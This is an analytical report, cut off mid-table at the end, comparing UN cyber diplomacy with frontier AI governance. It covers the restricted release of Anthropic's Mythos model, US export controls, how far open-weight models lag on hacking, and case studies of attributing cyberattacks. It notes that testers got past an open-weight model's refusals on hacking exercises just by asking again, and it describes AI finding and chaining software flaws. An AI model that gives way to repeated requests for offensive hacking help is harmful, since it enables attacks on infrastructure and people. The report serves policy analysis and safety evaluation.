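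Capability thresholds can become outdated quickly. If states had agreed in early 2025 to require outside testing for any model that scored above 50 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, the rule would have covered no models at first. By late 2026 it would have covered the leading models, and as cheaper models caught up, it would have started to cover systems that nobody had reason to worry about. States would then need to raise the threshold or choose a new test, but under the consensus rule, any government that preferred the old threshold could block the change.

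Test methods have the same problem. A test stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it, and a test that allows tools measures something different from one that doesn't. Camelli and de Mooij propose a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure, as an annex to a larger UN roadmap. An annex is a sensible place for details that change quickly, but only if governments can revise it without unanimous consent.

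Vehicle safety shows that a UN body can write technical rules at a reasonable speed. A group under the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which had long set standards for things like seat belts, began discussing cyber security for cars in 2018. In 2020 it approved UN Regulation No. 155, which sets a single standard for vehicle cyber security and its auditing. Japan and South Korea adopted the rules although neither belongs to the commission, and by 2024 the regulation also covered scooters and motorcycles. The Freeman Spogli article concludes from this that governments should update existing rules, field by field, before they build a new framework for AI.

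That would work for AI in cars or medical devices, but less well for a frontier model, which is not part of any one product and may be dangerous before anyone has built a product with it. The vehicle group also had an existing system to add to and manufacturers who wanted to sell in many countries under one standard. The Scientific Panel could supply evidence for AI thresholds, but its mandate keeps it from setting them.

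A more basic objection is that faster agreement may not change what states do. Cyber operations hit power grids, nuclear facilities and election systems while the experts were still negotiating, and most of those responsible went unpunished. But governments kept attacking infrastructure after they agreed to a norm against it in 2015. Agreeing to that norm ten years earlier would probably have made little difference unless states had also been more willing to follow it.

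Delay could do more harm with AI. A cyber norm governs behaviour that states repeat, so a late norm can still apply to the next attack. But once a developer has released a dangerous open-weight model, a later rule cannot remove the copies already made. The Panel warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is a good reason to settle in advance who may order a delay or a test, even if the exact threshold has to be set later.

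### Faster routes and what they cost

Talks between the United States and China on AI have also been slow, although two governments should be able to move faster than 193. The two countries held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after their presidents had agreed to it. It ended without a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Two years later, in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced the dialogue, along with a channel for AI incidents,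 after another summit in September.

Although the two countries went from agreement to announcement in only four months, they took almost three years to get a channel for incidents, counting from the presidents' first agreement to talk in November 2023. The UN took no longer to set up the Global Dialogue.

The channel is also one of the easier things to agree on, because it commits neither side to anything until one of them uses it. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the government to seek an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. It also wanted the two sides to define what kind of threat from frontier AI would oblige them to slow down. That is harder to agree on, because such a definition could one day require a company to stop work.

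The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but none of the written statements included this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). The lack of a written agreement is a real loss compared with the UN's slow method. France could accuse a foreign government of breaking the cyber norms because they were written down, and nobody can quote a conversation in the same way. Other countries also have no part in these talks, although an accident with an American or Chinese model could easily harm them.

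A government acting alone can move even faster. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials decide which models count as "covered frontier models" through a classified process. They can update outdated thresholds without negotiating with anyone, but outsiders can't check whether the criteria make sense. Tanner and colleagues add that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing and, beyond identifying covered models, does not specify what the government should use the 30 days for.

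The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026, has the tightest timetable of all. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The first deadline falls 93 days after the signing. The UN's cyber diplomats took longer than that, from March to July 2026, to get from their organisational session to their first substantive one.

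The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so early auditors may have to choose their own criteria or wait. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks a promise to the White House but not a law, and a later president could lose interest. All six companies are American, and the Accord doesn't cover Chinese developers. It also gives other governments no say in the standards for models that their citizens use.

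## Who holds decisive capability: states or companies

The companies that signed the White House Accord control their models, so they can keep their promises about those models. Governments made the promises in the UN cyber norms because they were thought to carry out the most dangerous attacks. In both cases, the promise is useful only if whoever makes it has decisive capability, meaning the resources without which the harm could not happen.

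### What a serious cyberattack takes

An attacker who wants to switch off a foreign power station first has to get into its network, learn which computers control which equipment, and stay hidden until the attack. Intelligence agencies have an advantage because they already spend years getting into foreign networks to spy. The attacker also needs zero-days, which are software flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about. A flaw becomes much less useful once the manufacturer finds and repairs it, so a serious attacker keeps a stock of them. Trained people then have to turn the flaws into reliable tools, and someone has to be willing to give the order, knowing that the victim may retaliate.

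Governments hold most offensive cyber capabilities. As many as fifty countries may have them, according to Lewis's article for RUSI, although he doesn't regard most countries as potential belligerents.

Companies do much of the work of cyber defense. Walden (2026) points out in *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready* that private firms own and operate most American critical infrastructure, while state and local agencies run some of the water and power systems. Software makers write the patches, and security companies often detect an attack before any government knows how large it is.

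Companies also build tools for cyberattacks, however. The Israeli company NSO Group sells government agencies a program called Pegasus that can take over a phone without its owner touching anything, so a government with few skilled hackers can buy an ability that would take years to build. But governments still have considerable power over NSO. It needs export licences from Israel's defence ministry, and the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2021.

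Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment, shut down hospitals without orders from any state. They can do so with fewer resources because they try many targets and attack whichever is badly protected, so they don't need to break into a particular hospital. But they do need a country whose police leave them alone, and that is still up to a government.

States can also lose control of their tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered a flaw in the way Windows computers share files and built a tool, EternalBlue, that used it to take over machines remotely. The NSA reportedly kept the flaw from Microsoft for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool. By the end of June, North Korean hackers had used it in the WannaCry attack, and Russian military intelligence had used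 it in the NotPetya attack. Both attacks spread through computers without the fix.

An agreement among states could have covered the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret and the later decisions to use it in attacks, but it could not have bound the Shadow Brokers, whom nobody has publicly identified.

### What frontier AI takes

Training a leading model requires a very large number of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs many of them, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. A developer also needs researchers who can keep a training run from going wrong, and methods that the leading companies mostly keep to themselves, such as how they select data and reward a model for good answers. Training produces a set of weights, and anyone who obtains them can skip the earlier steps and needs only enough chips to run the model.

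Few organisations can train frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States lead, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are some months behind. Governments buy and test these companies' models, but none is known to have trained its own frontier model.

| | Offensive cyber operations | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is hard to acquire | Access to the target, unknown flaws, trained units | Chips, research staff, training methods, weights |
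| Main holders | Governments, perhaps as many as fifty | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| What outsiders can see | Very little, since an attack depends on surprise | Products and published test results, but not unreleased models |
| Who decides | A government decides whether to attack | A company decides whom to give the model to; users decide what to do with it |
| What a thief gets | A tool that fails on repaired machines | A model that keeps all its abilities |

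The last row is a reason to worry more about stolen weights than about another EternalBlue. Installing Microsoft's patch protected a computer against EternalBlue, but patching one flaw does not stop a model that can find others.

### Who received Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

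Governments spend years building up large stocks of unknown software flaws. Anthropic produced one in weeks with Mythos Preview, and it attributes the model's hacking ability to general skill at programming and reasoning. The model did not supply the other things a serious attack needs, such as long-standing access to a particular target or a reason to attack it. But it gave a company plenty of a resource that had belonged mainly to intelligence agencies and the firms that sell to them.

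Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States.

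Governments knew about this decision but did not make it. Anthropic told the newsletter Platformer (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that it had briefed senior American officials before the launch on what the model could do in attack and defence. They included officials from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* also mentions briefings in Britain. No American law required Anthropic to get permission before training the model or choosing who could use it.

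By 17 April the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Later that month it opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

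On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, a bigger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, so officials had presumably dropped their objection or agreed to the expansion with conditions.

Anthropic still decides who can use each version of its most capable model. As of November 2026 there are two, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has safeguards that block or limit dangerous uses. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

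### What an agreement among states could have changed

Even if the UN cyber norms had been binding, Anthropic could still have done what it did. The norms would have restricted only what a government did with Mythos after obtaining it.

A treaty about AI developers could have changed more. If states had agreed to require official approval before anyone shared a model with this much hacking ability, Anthropic would have needed an American regulator's approval, perhaps under criteria agreed with other governments. Those governments might also have negotiated early access for their own hospitals and power companies, which often run the same software as American ones but mostly had to wait until at least June.

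Even that treaty would have applied late. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and its weights were already on servers where they could be stolen. States could have acted earlier only under a rule covering training or internal use.

### How the American government used its power in June

A government can act against an AI company without a treaty, as the US administration did against Anthropic on 12 June. By then Anthropic had released two newer models, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Another company told officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, but Anthropic did not agree, according to an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring a licence before anyone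 outside the United States, or any foreign national inside it, could use either model.

Anthropic received an American export-control order by letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers that night. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

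Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique the company reviewed had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was proportionate.

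The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. In 18 days the government had obtained commitments covering future models, far more than the UN cyber talks have ever obtained from a company.

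Governments have other ways to put pressure on developers:

- **Procurement.** Anthropic refused to change its Pentagon contract to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government tried to declare the company a supply-chain risk. A judge had blocked that label at the time of the Mythos launch, although Axios was describing the company as on a Pentagon blacklist by June.
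- **Testing.** The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Testing gives officials knowledge that they would otherwise have to take from the company on trust.
- **Requests.** OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June because the government asked it to, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not "optimal".

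The US government needed a legal order to get Anthropic to comply, after a request had been enough for OpenAI. The order was also aimed at foreigners, because export controls are meant to keep technology from other countries, not to make it safer for everyone. Some European lawmakers saw the order as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for models their citizens use.

### How far behind open-weight models are

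Anthropic could obey the order because both models were closed. But a restriction on a closed model is effective only until someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities.

Open-weight models may not be far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of the best open-weight models on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because this lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

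The lags are longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of models on short exercises and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI and Barry, provides a third estimate.

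| What was measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, China | 93 days |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, United States | 177 days |
| Short hacking exercises (AISI) | GLM-5.2, China | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, China | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3, China | 6–7 months |

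AISI had measured a gap in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short exercises because it has fewer of them. The safeguards on the open-weight models hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few exercises, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

If the lag of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against such a prediction because Mythos was an unusually large jump. Anthropic guessed in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight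 insurgency* (2026).

Raschka's lag also leaves out anything companies keep private. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for weeks before the public knew of it, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also means the holders of the strongest models know things about the frontier that outsiders don't.

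### How UN cyber talks treat companies

Lewis writes that states negotiating the cyber norms in 2013 unanimously opposed private participation, and that their basic objections have not changed. Lewis describes a dinner that a large American technology company organised that year for the GGE's negotiators at the German mission to the UN, where nobody spoke when the host asked whether anyone wished to.

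States admitted 54 of the 86 organisations that applied to the second OEWG and vetoed Microsoft and the World Economic Forum, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. They also rejected the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 150 technology companies, and FIRST, an association of specialists who respond to cyberattacks. Most of the vetoes came from Russia and Ukraine. A researcher quoted in SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group* said Russia objected mostly to Western groups and Ukraine to Russian or pro-Russian ones. The states evidently judged applicants more by nationality than by expertise.

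The Global Mechanism's first round excluded an even larger share of applicants, 50 of 92. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that Russia alone objected to 43 of them. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for organisations that states blocked. *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives different totals, 43 of 70, but on either count most applicants were excluded, including the EU's own Institute for Security Studies. The chair asked the objecting governments to reconsider, and EU Cyber Direct reports that none did.

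More than 30 organisations and experts, including Microsoft, protested in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). They argued that outside advice matters much less once states have negotiated a text. Blocked groups can still send written comments and organise side events. They may also be able to join the thematic groups, although delegations disagree about whether the plenary's restrictions should apply there.

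Governments have a case for keeping companies out of negotiations. Lewis thinks that states with advanced cyber forces won't discuss them in front of outsiders, and that two major cyber powers won't negotiate seriously with companies present. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told SC Media that companies don't represent the will of citizens as countries do, but that an agreement needs companies' support to work.

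The cyber talks lose expertise when they exclude companies, but most of those who would order a serious attack are still represented. AI talks with the same rule would leave out the people who decide which models to train and who gets access to them. Any single government could keep Anthropic or Moonshot out of a plenary about the company's own model. The Global Dialogue on AI lets companies take part, but it makes no decisions that could bind them.

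### Whom a treaty would have to bind

The Mythos case suggests that a treaty among states would miss the organisations that matter if it were modelled on the cyber norms. This is much less of a problem for a treaty that obliges governments to regulate companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Each member has to make the ban part of its own criminal law, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, even though chemical companies did not have to sign the treaty.

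A treaty of this type might be easier to enforce for frontier AI than for cyber operations. Inspectors checking a ban on offensive cyber tools would have to examine dozens of programmes that are useful only while they stay secret. The leading AI companies have known addresses and paying customers, and nearly all of them are under US or Chinese jurisdiction. The US Commerce Department stopped Anthropic with a single letter. China also has some of the means to enforce a treaty, since its 2023 rules require a security assessment for public AI services that could sway opinion, though the rules are mainly about controlling content.

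Because only two governments are involved, either one can also easily prevent an agreement. Each benefits from its companies' success and would worry that the other was cheating. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. In June the American government blocked foreigners' access to two models. A treaty might require it to withhold a model from its own companies and armed forces as well, which would be much harder to accept.

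The leading open-weight models also come from American and Chinese companies, so they do not defeat the idea. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Amazon are as easy to find as Anthropic, but their governments would have to act before the weights are public.

It should be easier to bind a few companies through two governments than to police dozens of secret state programmes. But this advantage depends on frontier AI remaining commercial. If governments moved the strongest models into classified programmes, inspectors would face the same secrecy that protects cyber weapons. Cheaper training would also weaken the advantage, because companies in many more countries could build dangerous models and a treaty between the United States and China would cover a shrinking share of developers.

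## How cyberattacks are attributed

A treaty that binds AI developers, like a norm that binds states, depends on someone finding out who broke it. Governments have faced this problem in cyberspace since the 1990s. A government that invokes the UN norms has to name an offender to criticise or punish. Similarly, international law allows a state to take countermeasures, meaning steps that would otherwise be illegal, only against the state that wronged it.

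Herbert Lin, writing for the Hoover Institution, separates three things that people call attribution: finding the machine an attack came from, finding the person who operated it, and finding the party ultimately responsible. All three involve factual uncertainty. The third also raises legal and political questions that computer forensics cannot settle.

### From the victim's machines to an accusation

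Investigators usually start with traces of a break-in on the victim's network. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the main kinds: a computer contacting a suspicious internet address, a file that matches known malware, or a telltale pattern, such as deceptive emails to junior staff followed by unauthorised remote logins. Investigators use these traces to work out how the intruders got in and what they wanted. For example, one spying program that researchers exposed in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

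Investigators then look for links to earlier attacks. Hackers reuse code and servers because replacing them takes time and money. They also keep regular working hours, which can suggest their time zone. The Chinese officers whom the United States indicted in 2014 had set their systems to stop checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Each clue is weak by itself, since many groups share the same tools and anyone can change a clock or insert a few foreign words.

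Computer files rarely reveal who ordered an attack, so investigators also need other sources. After hackers broke into American military and research networks in 1998, a case known as Moonlight Maze, the Pentagon used intercepted communications and human informants, and checked old aerial images of suspect buildings for new communications equipment. It attributed the intrusions to Russia with reasonable certainty. Investigators can also use public sources. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's alias to a man whose online photo album showed military hats and a building in Shanghai that turned out to be the headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

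Analysts then compare the possible explanations and say how confident they are in the best one. "High confidence" means good evidence from several sources, not proof. Finally, political leaders decide whether to accuse anyone. An accusation can expose an informant, and it creates pressure to respond. In a 2012 speech, the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a virus that had crippled computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. He brought up Iran a few paragraphs later without connecting the two, but the press understood him to be blaming Iran. In other cases governments go further and issue indictments or impose sanctions that freeze the assets of the people and companies they name.

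The people who answer the technical, political and legal questions work to different standards:

| Question | Who answers it | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: whose tools, servers and operators did this? | Companies and intelligence agencies | A stated level of confidence |
| Political: should the government accuse anyone, and what should it do next? | Ministers and their advisers | Whatever they think justifies the risk |
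| Criminal law: did this person commit a crime? | Prosecutors and courts | In the United States, probable cause to charge and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
| International law: is a state responsible? | Other governments and, rarely, an international court | No agreed standard |

### How good the evidence has to be

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, whereas earlier writers on cyber security treated it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solved or didn't. Its quality depends on the investigators' skill and time, and on how careful the attackers were. It also depends on politics, because governments spend more on investigating more damaging attacks and decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. Rid and Buchanan sum this up as "attribution is what states make of it". Kuerbis, Badiei and colleagues, in *Understanding transnational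 attribution*, agree that political stakes affect the decision to go public, and stress that attribution is what makes offenders accountable.

Governments set their own standards for attributing cyberattacks, so outsiders can't easily tell a well-founded accusation from a convenient one. Eichensehr (2020) accepts that politics may decide whether one government accuses another, but proposes that any government doing so publicly be legally required to release enough evidence for others to check the claim. The United States, Britain and France have opposed such a requirement. Their worry about sources is legitimate, since intercepting people's phone calls stops being useful once they know about it. But Rid and Buchanan, who take secrecy seriously, think governments would gain from publishing more, because outside experts can find mistakes and other organisations can use the details to defend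 themselves.

### When a state answers for hackers it supports

The law is simplest when government officers carry out an attack. Whatever they do in their official role counts as an act of the state, even if they disobey orders. A government can make its responsibility harder to prove by giving the work to contractors or criminals, a practice that *Honing Cyber Attribution* examines.

For such groups, the usual test is Article 8 of the rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, completed in 2001. A group's conduct counts as the state's if the group was carrying out the state's instructions or was under its "direction or control". A ministry that tells a gang to wipe a power company's computers clearly meets this test. Control is more difficult, and international courts have disagreed about how much of it the test requires:

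- **Effective control.** In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had funded, armed and trained them. It had not controlled the particular operations in which the abuses took place.
- **Overall control.** In 1999 judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test for organised armed groups. The state has to support the group and help plan its general activities, but need not direct each operation.

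*Control in International Law* (Rikhof and Cocan, 2019) compares the effective control and overall control tests. The International Court of Justice kept to effective control in 2007, so that test is the safer guide to when a state is responsible.

Suppose a ministry pays a group of hackers, supplies their malware and tells them which countries to target. The group then shuts down a foreign hospital on its own initiative. The government is probably not responsible for the attack under the first test, but might well be under the second. If the government had merely tolerated the group, it would not be responsible under either test, and the victim would have to rely on the norm about harm from a state's territory.

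Forensic evidence can connect an attack to a group, but it seldom shows what a ministry told the group to do. In 2021 the last GGE agreed on what states should consider when they attribute an attack, as Gavrilovic, Grottola and colleagues (2025) note in *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations at the United Nations*. The list includes technical features, the scale of the damage, the wider context and any consultations between the states concerned, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

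### Sony Pictures, 2014

On 24 November 2014, a threatening message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace appeared on staff computers at Sony Pictures. The attackers had stolen unreleased films and financial records, and left thousands of computers unusable. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to assassinate the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un.

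The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives three reasons. The malware shared code and encryption methods with earlier North Korean malware. It contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean ones. The tools also resembled those North Korea had used against South Korean banks and media in 2013. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources.

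Many security specialists were unconvinced. Schneier's *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?* (2014) called such clues "circumstantial at best" and easy to fake, and recalled how wrong the government had been about Iraq's weapons. He conceded that the government might have better evidence it was keeping secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014) reported that the security firm Norse suspected a former employee. Another firm analysed 20 unusual phrases in the hackers' messages and found that 15 matched Russian and nine matched Korean.

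In January 2015, FBI director James Comey said the Sony hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their location, exposing North Korean internet addresses (Fortune, 2015). CrowdStrike also blamed North Korea with high confidence, based on its own research, according to Business Insider's *Stop Saying North Korea Didn't Hack Sony*.

The government published a much stronger case in September 2018, almost four years after the attack. The affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) draws on about 100 search warrants covering some 1,000 email and social media accounts, and about 85 formal requests to foreign countries. It contains answers to the sceptics' main objections.

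| Objection in 2014 | Evidence in the affidavit |
|---|---|
| The hackers mentioned the film only after the press had | In September, someone using a false name posted links to malware on the Facebook pages of two of the film's actors |
| The malware contained the names of Sony's computers, so an insider must have helped | It contained about 10,000 names, which the hackers had probably collected while exploring the network in secret |
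| Anyone can copy code | The same accounts, devices and internet addresses connected the Sony attack to others, and a North Korean address had scanned a Sony server two months before the attack |

Prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who they say worked for a North Korean front company. The Treasury sanctioned him and the company the same day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. Park was believed to be in North Korea, and no court has tested the evidence against him. Even so, this much detail makes the insider theory very hard to defend. The sceptics were right that the public evidence in December 2014 was thin, but the FBI's conclusion was almost certainly correct.

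### The Winter Olympics, 2018

The malware that struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, contained false evidence against North Korea. During the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018, it shut down Wi-Fi and display monitors and took the Games' website offline, so some visitors could not print their tickets, according to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. The part that erased files looked like the work of the Lazarus Group, the security industry's name for the hackers behind the Sony attack. Other parts resembled Chinese tools. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the ceremony, warned that someone might have mixed the clues on purpose.

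Kaspersky, a Russian security company, proved in March that the most striking clue was a forgery. Programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a hidden record of those tools, called a Rich header. The record in the Olympic malware was identical to one in a Lazarus program. But it listed a 1990s version of the tools, while the malware contained code that only the 2010 version produces, so someone had copied the record from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky also found a second copy of the malware with a genuine record. The attackers had apparently built that copy in a hurry, less than two hours after the attack on the Games' hotels, and forgotten to add the fake. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) adds that Lazarus had protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas the password here was "123".

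The forgery didn't reveal who had made it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still treated attribution as an open question, although it noted methods that a Russian-speaking group also used. A security analyst named Matonis found that a series of infected Word documents had connected to an overlapping set of servers, and he checked every web domain those servers had hosted. This led him to a hacking operation against the 2016 American election, according to a Wired article quoted by Slashdot (2019).

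Within weeks of the 2018 Winter Olympics opening ceremony, American officials anonymously blamed the attack on Russian military intelligence, the GRU. A formal accusation came only in October 2020, 32 months after the attack, when US prosecutors indicted six officers of GRU Unit 74455 for this and other operations, as Lawfare reported. Britain publicly blamed the GRU four days later, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. Because the accused were serving officers, nobody had to prove that Russia controlled a private group.

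The deception failed partly because a forged clue has to match the other evidence. Servers are also harder to fake than code, since an attacker needs working ones. But investigators took a month to expose the forgery, and a government under pressure to retaliate might not have waited that long.

### What naming the offenders changed

Attribution improved greatly after about 2010, and attackers could no longer count on staying anonymous. US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said in 2012 that two years of heavy investment in forensics was producing results, and security companies began publishing reports that identified individual military units.

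Naming offenders rarely changed their conduct for long. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in February 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and returned to its usual level after about 160. The hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea in 2014 stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and released WannaCry in 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that a conspiracy by GRU officers continued until at least October 2019, 20 months after Western governments had blamed the Russian military for NotPetya.

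The accused usually live in countries that won't hand them over, and their governments have often already decided that the attacks are worth some criticism. North Korea was also under heavy sanctions before it attacked Sony, so it had less to lose from new ones. Rid and Buchanan foresaw this in 2014, when they warned of "a lax de-facto norm of negligible consequences". The best counterexample is the fall in Chinese commercial hacking from mid-2014, but public exposure was only one of several causes. Fear of exposure may also have prevented some attacks without outsiders knowing, because governments don't announce the attacks they cancel.

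Publishing technical details sometimes had a quicker effect than accusing a country. The operators of one Spanish-language spying campaign dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report in February 2014. Two other campaigns disappeared in 2013 after reports that didn't suggest a country. Once defenders know which servers and programs to look for, the attackers have to replace those tools, whether or not anyone has identified them.

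### Proposals for an international attribution body

In the Sony dispute, the public depended heavily on one government's secret evidence, and most countries can't collect such evidence themselves. In 2016, Microsoft proposed an international body, modeled on the IAEA, in which experts from governments, companies and universities would examine major attacks and publish their findings. "Stateless Attribution", a 2017 RAND study sponsored by Microsoft, proposed a consortium of independent experts without government members, so that no state could steer the results.

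Governments created neither of the proposed bodies. A body that included governments could receive intelligence, but its members would include the main suspects. Excluding governments would make it more independent, but it would then have to rely on what victims and companies were willing to share, which is often not enough to show who ordered an attack. The states with the best intelligence also had little reason to want either body, because they can already make accusations when it suits them, and an outside body might contradict them or publish its findings during a delicate negotiation. Eichensehr thinks an international body could be useful, but only as an addition to the present system, in which many governments and companies investigate separately and can check each other's work.

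The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did create something similar. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let the treaty's inspectors identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The vote passed because the convention allows decisions by a two-thirds majority. In the UN cyber talks, Russia alone could have blocked the proposal. The General Assembly could set up a cyber attribution body by majority vote, but it could not make governments hand over their intelligence.

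## How AI-caused harm is traced, and who answers for it

The main open question after a cyberattack is usually who was behind it. If malware erased a company's computers, the malware clearly caused the damage, and whoever released it clearly had a duty not to. When AI causes harm, investigators may have to answer four questions separately: which system acted, who was running it, whether it caused the harm, and who had a duty to prevent it. Which of these are hard to answer depends on the incident.

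| Question | Someone misuses a model | An agent does something nobody asked for | A chatbot may have contributed to a suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
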